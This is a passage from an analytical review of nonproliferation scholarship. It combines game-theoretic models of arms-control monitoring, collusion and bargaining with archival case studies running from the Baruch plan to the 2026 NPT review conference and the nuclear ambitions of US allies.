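| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to be found |
| W | B's payoff once it is armed | 7 |
| V | B's payoff if A catches it and the deal ends | 3 |
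| S | Surplus, meaning what the two states together gain from having a deal | 1 |

When δ is 0.9, receiving 1 every period forever is worth 10. The payoffs W, V and S are shares of that 10. Without a deal, B gets 3, A gets 6, and arming or fighting uses up the remaining 1.

Without a deal, B tries to arm and keeps inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that B stays closed because inspectors would learn things that help A in a conflict. The secrecy is not meant to hide B's programme, since A already assumes that it exists. Refusing inspections is therefore weak evidence that a state is arming.

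A closed deal is an arms limit checked only by each side's own intelligence, such as satellites, intercepted messages and spies. A rewards B for not arming and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating. Such a deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V).

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance that the attempt succeeds times what B gains by being armed rather than caught, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most the whole surplus S, and B loses it if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then knows, or if it fails and A detects it.

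When λ is 0.1, the temptation is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.26. The left-hand side is 0.09 + 0.81τ, so A must detect at least 21 per cent of failed attempts. If B's engineers improve and λ rises to 0.2, the temptation rises to 0.62 and the required detection rate to 61 per cent. Doubling the speed of arming therefore nearly triples the detection rate A needs. The example holds S and V fixed to isolate this effect. In the full model both depend on the other quantities, and with these values S could be no more than about half the value used here, which would make the required detection rates higher.

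The stakes matter as much as the speed. If λ stays at 0.2 but W − V falls from 4 to 2, the required rate drops from 61 per cent to 11 per cent. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect that holding a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons would take less monitoring than holding it to none, since the first bomb changes far more than the hundred-and-first. They also expect closed deals on warships to be easier than closed deals on cyber weapons of similar military value, because a warship is large and doesn't look like anything civilian.

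### What inspectors carry home

If spies cannot see enough, B can admit inspectors, allow flights over its territory or report its own activities. An arms limit checked with the monitored side's cooperation is an open deal. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also learn where the air defences are, which units are under strength or which officers are disloyal. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, because monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal information that helps the other side fight or compete.

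An open deal has to meet a version of the first condition, with the higher τ and with S and V adjusted because A may now strike while B is exposed. It also has to meet a second one. Let X be A's payoff from a conflict fought with the knowledge that inspections provide. Then

1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

The left side adds up what has to come out of the total of 10. This period's 1 is already divided. The deal must also give B at least 2.96, because B could instead expel the inspectors and start to arm, which with λ at 0.1 is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × (0.7 + 2.7) = 2.96. Subtracting both amounts from 10 leaves at most 6.04 for A in today's terms, or about 6.7 from the next period on. If inspections raise A's payoff from conflict above 6.7, no division of the total satisfies both sides. A would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, and B expects this and keeps the inspectors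 out.

A small difference in how much inspections help A can decide whether agreement is possible. A expects 6 without a deal, so inspections that improved its prospects to 6.5 would do no harm, but inspections that improved them to 7 would make agreement impossible. Coe and Vaynman have found a second commitment problem here, because A, the inspecting power, cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns, just as B cannot credibly promise not to arm.

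Without the trade-off, a deal is always possible in the model, however great the temptation to cheat. Even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly, they could still agree to ban it. Under perfect monitoring, A would see B cheating and respond at its usual speed, just as it would have without a deal. The agreement therefore leaves A no worse off militarily, and while it lasts both states save the expense of the race. Fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states arm, since B could remove that fear by accepting full inspection, so there must also be something that makes inspection dangerous for B.

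The theorem assumes short periods, in which B has only a small chance of success before A can react. With the numbers above, the period is too long if λ rises to 0.3. The temptation is then 0.98, while the left-hand side of the first condition cannot exceed 0.9 even when τ is 1, so no detection rate is high enough. If the same period is divided into three, with a chance of detection in each, A needs to catch only about 34 per cent of failed attempts each time. The result therefore holds only if inspectors detect cheating soon enough for A to act, which even perfect inspections would not ensure if a state could complete the technology between them.

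How severe the trade-off is depends on the weapon and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. The first is easier because reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants are few, large and slow. This bottleneck slows a programme down and lets inspectors check it without seeing much else. Making the bomb itself is quick, needs little space and can pass for conventional explosives testing, so inspectors would have to roam through military bases. Inspections reveal little in a country where civilian firms own the relevant plants and the press already reports on the army, but a lot where the army owns the plants and the government hides its weaknesses from its own people.

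In the model, A sometimes misses cheating but never raises a false alarm. With dual-use technology, however, an innocent purchase may look like a violation. If A punished every suspicious purchase, honest states would lose part of the reward for complying, but if it waited for certainty, τ would fall. The model also shows only that a deal can exist. Mutual distrust is a stable outcome too, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, however good the monitoring is.

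These limits affect how well the theory can be tested. It predicts closed deals where a state's own intelligence is good enough, open deals where inspections reveal little beyond compliance, and no deal otherwise. Nobody can measure τ or X directly, so Coe and Vaynman look at what officials believed about them in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War. This is a fair test if the officials recorded their fears before the negotiations succeeded or failed. If a researcher instead infers a severe trade-off from the failure of a negotiation, no failed negotiation could count as evidence against the theory.

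### Different terms for different states

Two-player models leave out most states. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, asks how nuclear powers should deal with more than a hundred states that want the bomb to very different degrees. He pairs the non-nuclear states as local rivals. If both members of a pair stay unarmed, each gets 0. If only one arms, it gains the value of dominating its neighbour minus the cost of the bomb, and the neighbour loses from being dominated. If both arm, each bears the cost of the bomb and gains nothing.

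The nuclear powers can reward states that join a treaty, penalise those that stay out and impose a further penalty on members caught cheating. Suppose that dominating the neighbour is worth 5 and a bomb costs 1. A state that stays unarmed forgoes a net gain of 4, so the reward and the penalty for staying out must add up to 4. If the penalty is 1, the reward must be 3. To stop members from taking the reward and arming anyway, the penalty for cheating must be 5 if inspectors miss half of all cheats, and 17 if they miss four-fifths. When inspection is poor, deterring cheats can require a threat too large to be believed.

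If the nuclear powers punish outsiders more harshly, they must also threaten cheats with a harsher penalty. When the penalty for staying out rises to 2, they can cut the reward for joining to 2, but a member then has less to lose by cheating, so the penalty for cheating must also rise by 1. Verdier explains that pressure brings in reluctant members, who are harder to keep from cheating.

With many pairs of states, the nuclear powers must choose between one treaty for all and separate deals. Suppose that four states would join for rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A single treaty must offer each of them 4, for a total of 16, while separate deals would require only 10. But if each negotiation costs 3, the treaty comes to 19 and the four deals to 22. The treaty therefore costs less for states that are easy to satisfy. For a state that would need 8, adding a private promise costs less than raising everyone's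 reward. The nuclear powers make no offer to a state that would need more than its abstention is worth, and they may penalize it.

Verdier sorts the members and non-members of the NPT in roughly this way. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco ratified early on the treaty's standard terms. Members of the two Cold War alliances also had a superpower's security guarantee, and some faced specific threats. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out. In the model, intense local rivalries, national wealth and poor monitoring all make exclusion more likely.

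This kind of sorting is better at explaining which states signed the treaty than which states it restrained. Verdier concedes that some early members would probably have given up the bomb for much less than the treaty offered, so the treaty may have had almost no effect on whether they built weapons. Great powers could have changed the behaviour only of the states in the middle group, and we can infer little about the size of that group from the number of members.

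His model also assumes away the hardest part of the problem, which is explaining why the nuclear powers would act together under anarchy. He models them as one player and attributes their unity to repeated dealings that he does not analyse.

### Why rivals might share the work

Scholars had described the nuclear order either as a grand bargain, which most states accept because it suits them, or as a cartel, which the superpowers impose. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the bargain and the cartel depend on each other. A few states want the bomb even if others will then get it too, so the bargain collapses unless someone coerces those few. But coercion takes substantial resources, and the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply voluntarily.

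Two superpowers may collude to stop holdouts that neither would stop alone. Suppose that stopping all the holdouts costs 60 and is worth 40 to each superpower. Neither will act alone, but each will bear half the cost, 30, if the other does the same. If twice as many states hold out and the cost doubles to 120, each superpower's half is 60, which is more than the 40 it gains, so both give up. Voluntary compliance by most states keeps the cost of coercing the rest low enough to share, and the prospect of coercion reassures the compliant states that their neighbours won't arm. A small increase in the number of holdouts could therefore cause a large failure.

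Adding a third great power that also values success at 40 would reduce each power's share of the cost from 30 to 20, but it would also make enforcement less certain. Two powers would still find it worth paying 30 each if the third paid nothing, so each has reason to hope that the other two will do the work. That hope doesn't arise with only two powers, because each knows that the effort ends if it withdraws.

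Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers were willing to collude because newly nuclear allies caused trouble inside both alliances. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable and eager to stabilise Europe. In the model, either cause would raise the value of joint enforcement in the same way, so only documents can show which one motivated the leaders.

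Coe and Vaynman also say that their theory implies a substantial reduction in proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. The counterfactual comes from the theory itself, which implies that the bargain would have unravelled without collusion. Historical evidence that the superpowers colluded would support one step of the argument, but it would not show how many more states would otherwise have armed.

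Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that commerce is the main obstacle to restraint. Her theory is verbal rather than mathematical. Suppliers sell reactors, fuel and enrichment or reprocessing plants, buyers want the loosest terms they can get, and great powers act as "thwarters" who try to limit the sales. Suppliers care most about market share, so a buyer can threaten to go elsewhere and negotiate both a lower price and weaker safeguards. The buyer doesn't need to start a bidding war, because a supplier negotiating alone with it knows that rivals exist. By her account, the market contributed to the programmes of eight of the ten states that have built the bomb, all except the United States and Britain.

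She expects thwarting to work best when there is one great power, less well with two and worst with several, and to weaken as their rivalry intensifies. The number of states getting the bomb fell as she predicts, from seven in 1945–1974, when the superpowers were bitter rivals, to two in 1975–1990 and one in 1991–2014. But anything else that changed steadily over those seventy years, such as the NPT's membership or the number of determined states still without a bomb, would fit this decline equally well. The first seven also include the United States, which no other power was in a position to thwart.

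Gheorghe's ranking differs from what the collusion model suggests about a single dominant power. A lone power doesn't have to worry that a rival will exploit its restraint, but it must bear the whole cost. In the example above, one superpower that valued success at 40 would not spend 60 on it. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in Maddux's forum, raises the same difficulty when she asks what will happen if the United States is no longer willing or able to enforce the rules, and whether China would want to collude as the Soviet Union did. One power does better than two only if distrust is a greater obstacle than expense.

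Both theories give reasons to worry when there are three powers. The Quincy Institute's January 2026 policy brief, *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, warns of a looming three-way arms race between the United States, China and Russia, and says their competition is eroding the cooperation that the nonproliferation order relied on. It argues that renewed cooperation would serve all three. That may be true, but in the example with three payers, all three also benefit from enforcement, and each still prefers that the other two pay.

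### Patience makes bargaining harder

Powers that agree on the need for limits must still agree on which limits. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma leaves out this step because it contains only one way to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that there are almost always many ways to write an arms treaty or a trade deal, and that states rank them differently. States must therefore first bargain over the terms and then enforce what they have agreed.

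A long shadow of the future helps enforcement, as Axelrod and Oye argued, but Fearon shows that it can hurt bargaining. Suppose two suppliers of nuclear technology are considering two sets of export rules. The first is worth 3 a year to one supplier and 2 to the other, and the second reverses the shares. With no rules, both get nothing. The supplier offered 2 can accept now or hold out for a year, hoping its rival gives in. If δ is the discount factor, accepting is worth 2/(1 − δ) and holding out successfully is worth 3δ/(1 − δ), which is more whenever δ is above ⅔. At a δ of 0.9, accepting is worth 20 and holding out successfully is worth 27.

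The other supplier can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years. In the tournament game described earlier, cooperation became enforceable once δ reached ½. Between ½ and ⅔, these two suppliers would care enough about the future to honour a deal, but not enough to delay it for better terms. Above ⅔, they would still honour a deal but would have reason to put off making one. The range would differ with other payoffs, but the tension is general, because better terms are worth more the longer an agreement will last.

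Fearon thinks this explains the arms competition of the early Cold War better than fear of cheating does. Delay alone cannot confirm this explanation, since states that distrust each other's compliance also fail to sign. The two explanations call for different remedies. Better monitoring should bring the sides together if the obstacle is cheating, but it may make agreement harder if the obstacle is how to divide the gains, because each side will have to live with the terms of an agreement that is sure to be kept.

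## Archives: when rival powers enforced limits together

Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over international control of nuclear weapons. Both said they wanted it, but they could not agree on the terms.

On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to a new UN commission. An international authority would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order by banning the weapons first, destroying existing stocks within three months, and settling inspection afterwards with the veto intact. On 30 December the commission approved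 the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

Either order required one side to take most of the risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory while the United States still had the only bombs, and inspectors would have seen a country that American war planners knew little about. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise. This fits the commitment problem and the transparency–security trade-off well, but a better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and would probably have refused any arrangement that left him without a bomb.

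### The approach to Moscow about China

By 1963 both powers had large arsenals, and Washington wanted Soviet help against China's nuclear programme. In July President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a partial ban on nuclear tests. Harriman was also to ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, how he would limit or prevent the Chinese programme, and whether he would act himself or accept American action. Harriman reported that Khrushchev and Gromyko had brushed the subject aside several times. In September 1964 President Johnson's national security adviser raised it again with the Soviet ambassador, who replied that his government already took a Chinese bomb for granted. China tested one on 16 October.

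Khrushchev had reasons to want China's nuclear programme to fail. He had withdrawn Soviet help from it in 1959, and Soviet and Chinese delegations were quarrelling in Moscow when Harriman arrived. But helping the Americans against a communist state would have confirmed what Beijing was telling other communist parties about him. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the best records of these exchanges are American. In 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. This time the Americans gave no encouragement. Each superpower considered force against the same programme, but never when the other was willing to go along, so they could not share the burden of enforcement as the collusion model assumes.

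### The treaty and the NATO fleet

The two governments did better with a treaty, which did not require either of them to attack anyone. The main obstacle was the Multilateral Force, an American plan for a fleet of surface ships armed with nuclear missiles. NATO members would jointly own the ships and serve in multinational crews, while Washington kept a veto over firing. The Americans hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany, but the Soviet Union feared any step that brought West Germany closer to a bomb. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell 2023) identifies a bilateral deal on NATO nuclear sharing, worked out between 1964 and 1966, as the breakthrough that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

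The first American draft, in August 1965, would have allowed a joint NATO nuclear force as long as it did not increase the number of states or organisations that could use nuclear weapons independently. The first Soviet draft, a month later, would have denied non-nuclear states every kind of access, including through an alliance.

Article I of the final text bars both powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, even to allies. The United States gave up the fleet and any later scheme in which allies would own warheads. The Soviet Union dropped its demand to ban the existing arrangements, under which allied aircraft would carry American bombs in wartime, and accepted that Washington could discuss nuclear planning with its allies.

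Inspection took longer to settle. When the two delegations submitted identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on safeguards blank. West Germany and its neighbours wanted their own agency, Euratom, to carry out inspections, which Moscow regarded as self-inspection. The final article allows states to make safeguards agreements with the IAEA individually or as a group, so Euratom kept a role but the IAEA could check its work.

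McDonnell compares this success with two early Cold War efforts that failed, and concludes that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects to gain on the other, leaders think far ahead, and cheating is hard to hide. Cheating on the NATO deal would have been unusually hard to hide, because nobody could conceal a fleet with crews from several countries. Three cases are too few to show which condition mattered most. The deal is still hard for offensive realism to explain, because the United States dropped a project meant for its own allies when its main rival objected, and has not revived it. A defender of the theory could reply that Washington gave up little, because it had never intended to let the allies fire the missiles alone.

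### The suppliers' group

India's nuclear test in May 1974 exposed a gap in the rules. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1975 seven exporters began to meet privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not joined the treaty, so the group gave it a way to accept common rules without signing. The group, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published guidelines in 1978 that require buyers to promise not to make nuclear explosives and to accept safeguards on the listed items. The guidelines also call for "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants.

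The main disagreement set the United States and the Soviet Union against two American allies, France and West Germany. Washington and Moscow wanted to limit sales to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. France and West Germany, which were selling enrichment or reprocessing technology abroad, refused. Gheorghe's theory of the nuclear market predicts this conflict between exporters protecting their sales and great powers trying to block them. The superpowers could not impose the condition on the two allies, and the suppliers' group, which held no full meetings between 1978 and 1991, did not adopt it until 1992.

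### A test site in the Kalahari

The superpowers acted together much faster in August 1977. A Soviet satellite had spotted a site with two shafts 750 feet deep at Vastrap, in the South African Kalahari, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state. Brezhnev sent a similar letter to the British prime minister on 8 August. A newspaper report from the time, *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, says that Carter privately told Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet finding.

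Western governments then pressed Pretoria, and on 23 August Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test. Three days later its foreign ministry sent its embassies a cable, now in the Wilson Center's digital archive, which falsely stated that the country had no intention of developing a weapon and that the site was not for testing explosives. Joint pressure limited what South Africa did with its programme but did not end it. The country abandoned the site but built six bombs, without any acknowledged test, before dismantling them by 1991.

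South Africa was also an easy target for both superpowers. Another National Security Archive account describes how Carter's administration and the apartheid government were already in conflict over majority rule, so Carter was not acting against a close ally. Brezhnev lost nothing by exposing a government that Soviet-backed movements were fighting. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist on Russia and nonproliferation, calls the circumstances unusual but considers the case one of several in which the two rivals cooperated.

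The United States had more leverage than the Soviet Union because it supplied South Africa with nuclear fuel, but it soon used that leverage up. A 1978 law allowed the president to stop fuel exports to states that refused safeguards on all their facilities. By January 1979 South Africa's ambassador in Washington expected no further shipments, so his government had less reason to give up its bomb. The Wilson Center's *Advance Warning*, which reports the ambassador's view, judges Congress's intervention to have been counterproductive.

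### Allies, parity or Germany

To see whether the superpowers usually behaved this way, Coe and Vaynman (2015) collected data on how each superpower reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. If the superpowers were colluding, both should have pressed the state and neither should have helped it. Coe and Vaynman report that the data support their theory. Leopoldo Nuti, reviewing the study in Maddux's forum, accepts that they offer abundant evidence of collusion, including joint responses to suspicious nuclear activity, pressure on states to accept the treaty, and a refusal to assist or reassure those that wanted a bomb.

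Choosing cases this way is better than choosing famous crises, because a state's failure to join is on the public record whether or not a crisis followed. But it leaves out the states that joined promptly, so it cannot show whether they joined under pressure or out of indifference. Similar reactions also do not prove coordination, since two governments might respond in the same way to a programme they disliked for separate reasons. Nuti objects that sorting the world into nuclear and non-nuclear states hides the many in between. He adds that Coe and Vaynman's approach makes it hard to explain why a superpower changed its attitude towards a country.

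Nuti also disputes the motive. Coe and Vaynman argue that until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons. Nuti thinks Soviet missile strength and the German question explain the change better than trouble with France and China does. While the United States was secure from attack, it could safely station missiles in Europe and give its allies some say over them. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, a shared weapon might drag the United States into a nuclear war, so Washington wanted firm control. Moscow worried far more about Germany than about China. He sees the treaty as partly a result of the wish to stabilise Europe rather than the cause of it.

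The best documentary support for Nuti comes from Soviet dealings with India. He cites the historian Balazs Szalontai, who quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN as saying that the treaty was "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. West Germany had signed the treaty by then, and a nuclear India might help to balance China. After invading Afghanistan, the Soviet Union was willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistan's nuclear facilities.

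Nuti is probably right about the treaty's timing. But fear of Germany cannot explain Brezhnev's letters about South Africa, and it explains only part of Soviet interest in the suppliers' group, where West German exports were one worry among several. The superpowers may have learned to cooperate over Germany and then done so elsewhere when they had little to lose. Bidgood and Potter (2021), in *End of an Era*, argue that cooperation on nonproliferation tends to lead to more of it. A Moscow volume edited by Orlov and Semenov (2021), *Russia-U.S. Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue*, also stresses that the two countries kept working together despite their other quarrels. But all seven of Bidgood and Potter's cases are successes, so they cannot show how often such cooperation failed.

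### North Korea, from joint sanctions to a veto

From 1991 to 2014, American and Russian specialists worked together to secure nuclear weapons and material in the former Soviet Union. Matthew Bunn, writing in Bidgood and Potter's book, credits them with dramatic improvements. Both countries wanted to keep bombs away from terrorists, and neither had to punish a friendly country to do so.

North Korea was a harder test, because China has had a defence treaty with it since 1961. After the North's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council, including China and Russia, voted unanimously to impose sanctions. It tightened them after later tests, and in 2009 set up a panel of experts to report on violations. In December 2017 it capped North Korea's imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years. China, by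 far the North's largest trading partner, had voted for measures it would mostly have to enforce itself. The sanctions made the nuclear programme more expensive but did not stop it, and North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017.

According to the Quincy Institute, China's position changed in 2018, when it increasingly called for sanctions relief. China had always opposed pressure strong enough to topple the North Korean government and send refugees across the border. Russia's cooperation largely collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 and came to depend on North Korean arms. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, while thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained.

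The sanctions themselves remain in force because they have no expiry date and the United States can veto their removal. But the panel needed a new vote every year, so Russia could end it alone. When great powers cooperate through the Security Council, permanent measures are therefore harder to undo than those that need renewal, which a single veto can end.

Offensive realism explains this breakdown better than the theory of repeated games does. The Council fell apart because Russia openly came to value North Korean shells more than North Korean restraint, not because one power discovered another's secret cheating. But joint sanctions had grown stricter for eleven years, which is longer than offensive realism would predict, particularly since China was punishing its own ally.

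### The 2026 conference and the Shenzhen summit

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it. The latest conference ended on 22 May 2026, the third in a row without an agreed final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the conference's Vietnamese president, Do Hung Viet, never put the draft forward because he saw no consensus. The United States insisted on a line stating that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused it.

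The drafters dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. But the five recognised nuclear powers worked together methodically to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what was cut or weakened, including references to no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing fissile material. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the five powers' resistance as well as the Iran war. The other members did, however, defeat an American attempt to delete support for the treaty banning nuclear tests.

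The failure left every member's legal obligations in place. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the treaty's five nuclear powers that if they neglect their own promises, they should not assume others will keep theirs. The warning is reasonable, but Scheinman's *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide* (2021) finds only thin evidence linking particular disarmament steps to particular nonproliferation results.

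On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States held an unprecedented three-way summit in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It gives no date for the talks and does not name any country whose programme they would cover. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers had already declared, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), that "the further spread of such weapons must be prevented". Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later, and the United States broke off its strategic talks with Russia.

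China and the United States last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to continue because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. In a small change at Shenzhen, President Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that no arms control negotiations were under way in December. Averre (2026), in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*, blames the three governments' incompatible goals. The three agree that nobody else should get nuclear weapons, but they are not jointly enforcing that principle against Iran or North Korea.

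### How the theories fare

Repeated play explains the suppliers' group best, because a few exporters dealt with one another year after year. But India's test shows that quick detection helps only when a power wants the violation punished. Everyone knew about the explosion at once, but Moscow stayed silent because it saw some use in an Indian bomb.

Offensive realism correctly predicts that rivals put competition ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflict, as Russia did in 2024. It explains less well why the superpowers kept supporting the treaty through the hostile early 1980s. The collusion theory explains that support and the superpowers' restraint of their allies, but it goes too far if it implies that they opposed every new arsenal. They cooperated most readily when the target was isolated, like South Africa, or when cooperation also settled a larger problem between them, as it did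 with Germany.

The move from two great powers to three has coincided with weaker cooperation, as both Gheorghe's theory and the collusion model predict. But the war in Ukraine came in the same years and may also explain the change. China was already a party to the sanctions of 2006 to 2017, so three powers can enforce limits together when their other interests allow it.

These judgements depend on an uneven record. The United States has released far more of its nuclear records than Russia or China has, so historians know more about what Harriman reported from Moscow than about what Khrushchev told his colleagues afterwards. Crises also produce letters, cables and memoirs, which makes the Kalahari episode easy to reconstruct. If Soviet officials quietly talked an East European ally out of exploring a bomb, there may have been no crisis, and a historian working mainly from American files would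 be unlikely to find out.

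## Archives: how powers treated allies and friends that wanted the bomb

American files are better suited to testing whether a great power restrains its friends. *Article Review 50* (Miller 2016) cites a count in which 12 of the 27 states under American protection during the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka 2018) finds only three such states among those with Soviet defence treaties: China, North Korea and Romania. The American figure shows that protection was often not enough to stop allies from exploring or pursuing the bomb. It does not prove that protection has no effect, because Washington protected states in serious danger, and those states had the most reason to want a bomb.

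### Protection as a substitute and as a threat

A security guarantee can make an ally's own bomb unnecessary, but Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the protector may also need to threaten to withdraw the guarantee if the ally builds one. Even if today's commitment is strong, an endangered ally can't be sure that its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it may want a bomb as insurance. The protector therefore has to combine this threat with a promise to stay if the ally doesn't build a bomb.

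Suppose that an ally values reliable protection at 100 and a bomb of its own at 40, and that its protector threatens to leave if it builds one. If the ally is 90 per cent sure of protection without a bomb and fully believes the threat, abstaining is worth 90 and building is worth 40. If it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the protector would stay anyway, building is worth 110 and the threat fails. The threat also fails if the ally is only 30 per cent sure of protection without a bomb, because abstaining is then worth 30, less than the bomb. A protector that brings its troops home to save money therefore weakens both its promise and its threat.

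Lanoszka objects that allies want the bomb because they fear abandonment, so threatening to abandon them may make matters worse. He thinks allies judge a guarantee mainly by the number of American troops on their soil, and that economic and technological pressure works better than threats to leave. In the example, he is right about an ally whose confidence has already collapsed, but Gerzhoy is right about one that still has a lot to lose.

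### West Germany: a signature without a bomb programme

In 1954 West Germany promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, which left open buying them or making them abroad with partners. In June 1963 American intelligence reported no sign of a plan for an independent force, according to the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Three years later, according to another estimate cited by the National Security Archive, the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years. Washington worried about what a later German government might do with that capability.

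In September 1962 President Kennedy told the British defence minister that if Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider its troop commitment and "might even have to 'haul out'". Because he said this to a British minister, it is better evidence of his thinking than of a threat to Bonn. Gerzhoy relies more on a February 1968 conversation between President Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, and Rainer Barzel, an envoy of Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger. Rostow warned that refusing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a national weapon would "tear apart the Alliance" and might lead to Germany's destruction.

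Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. Barzel apparently left it out of his written summary for Kiesinger, and Kiesinger never signed the treaty. Washington also found it hard to put economic pressure on a country it needed on the front line. Under a 1964 agreement, Bonn was to offset the cost of American troops by buying American arms, but in the first year it paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion agreed.

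West Germany signed the NPT on 28 November 1969, weeks after Willy Brandt, Kiesinger's foreign minister, replaced him as chancellor. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969* describes how the old coalition had been deadlocked. Brandt wanted to sign to improve relations with the East, while Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauß threatened to break up the government if it signed. In a note attached to its signature, Germany stated its understanding that NATO would continue to ensure its security. The note is reproduced in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020). The American secretary of state reaffirmed the guarantee the same day, according to the State Department's *FRG and Swiss NPT Signatures* (1969). Germany ratified the treaty in 1975.

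The change of government explains the timing, but it does not rule out pressure. An American diplomat reported in 1967 that none of the 50 or 60 top German politicians and officials supported the treaty, yet many Germans believed they had no real choice but to join. The treaty's other supporters, in both Cold War camps, wanted Germany to join. This wider pressure probably mattered more than Rostow's warning, and it helps explain why Germany signed. But it is not evidence that Washington stopped a German bomb, because even the treaty's German opponents were not proposing to build one.

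### South Korea and Taiwan: programmes that stopped and restarted

South Korea's nuclear weapons programme began after the United States cut its protection. In March 1970 President Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions there, which reduced the force from about 61,000 troops to 40,000. That August Vice President Spiro Agnew said the rest would leave within five years, and President Park Chung-hee's government set up the agencies that would later oversee nuclear weapons research. Project 890, a weapons programme, was under way by 1972. The American nuclear weapons in South Korea had not changed, so Lanoszka concludes that the loss of troops was what alarmed Park.

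Washington discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme in late 1974. Over the next two years it threatened to stop financing the country's second nuclear power station and pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant. President Ford also shelved further troop cuts. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, and France withdrew from the sale. People interviewed later described threats to end the alliance, but Lanoszka finds no document that clearly contains such a threat. The British ambassador's note of a conversation with his American colleague records a narrower threat to cut off economic aid and remove the American nuclear weapons.

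President Carter nearly undid this settlement. In May 1977 he ordered all American ground troops out of South Korea by 1982. He also wanted Park told that making nuclear weapons would end the security relationship, but the threat was weak because he was already withdrawing the troops. Carter later abandoned the withdrawal. South Korean scientists carried out forbidden experiments in plutonium separation and uranium enrichment in the 1980s, though on a much smaller scale than a weapons programme.

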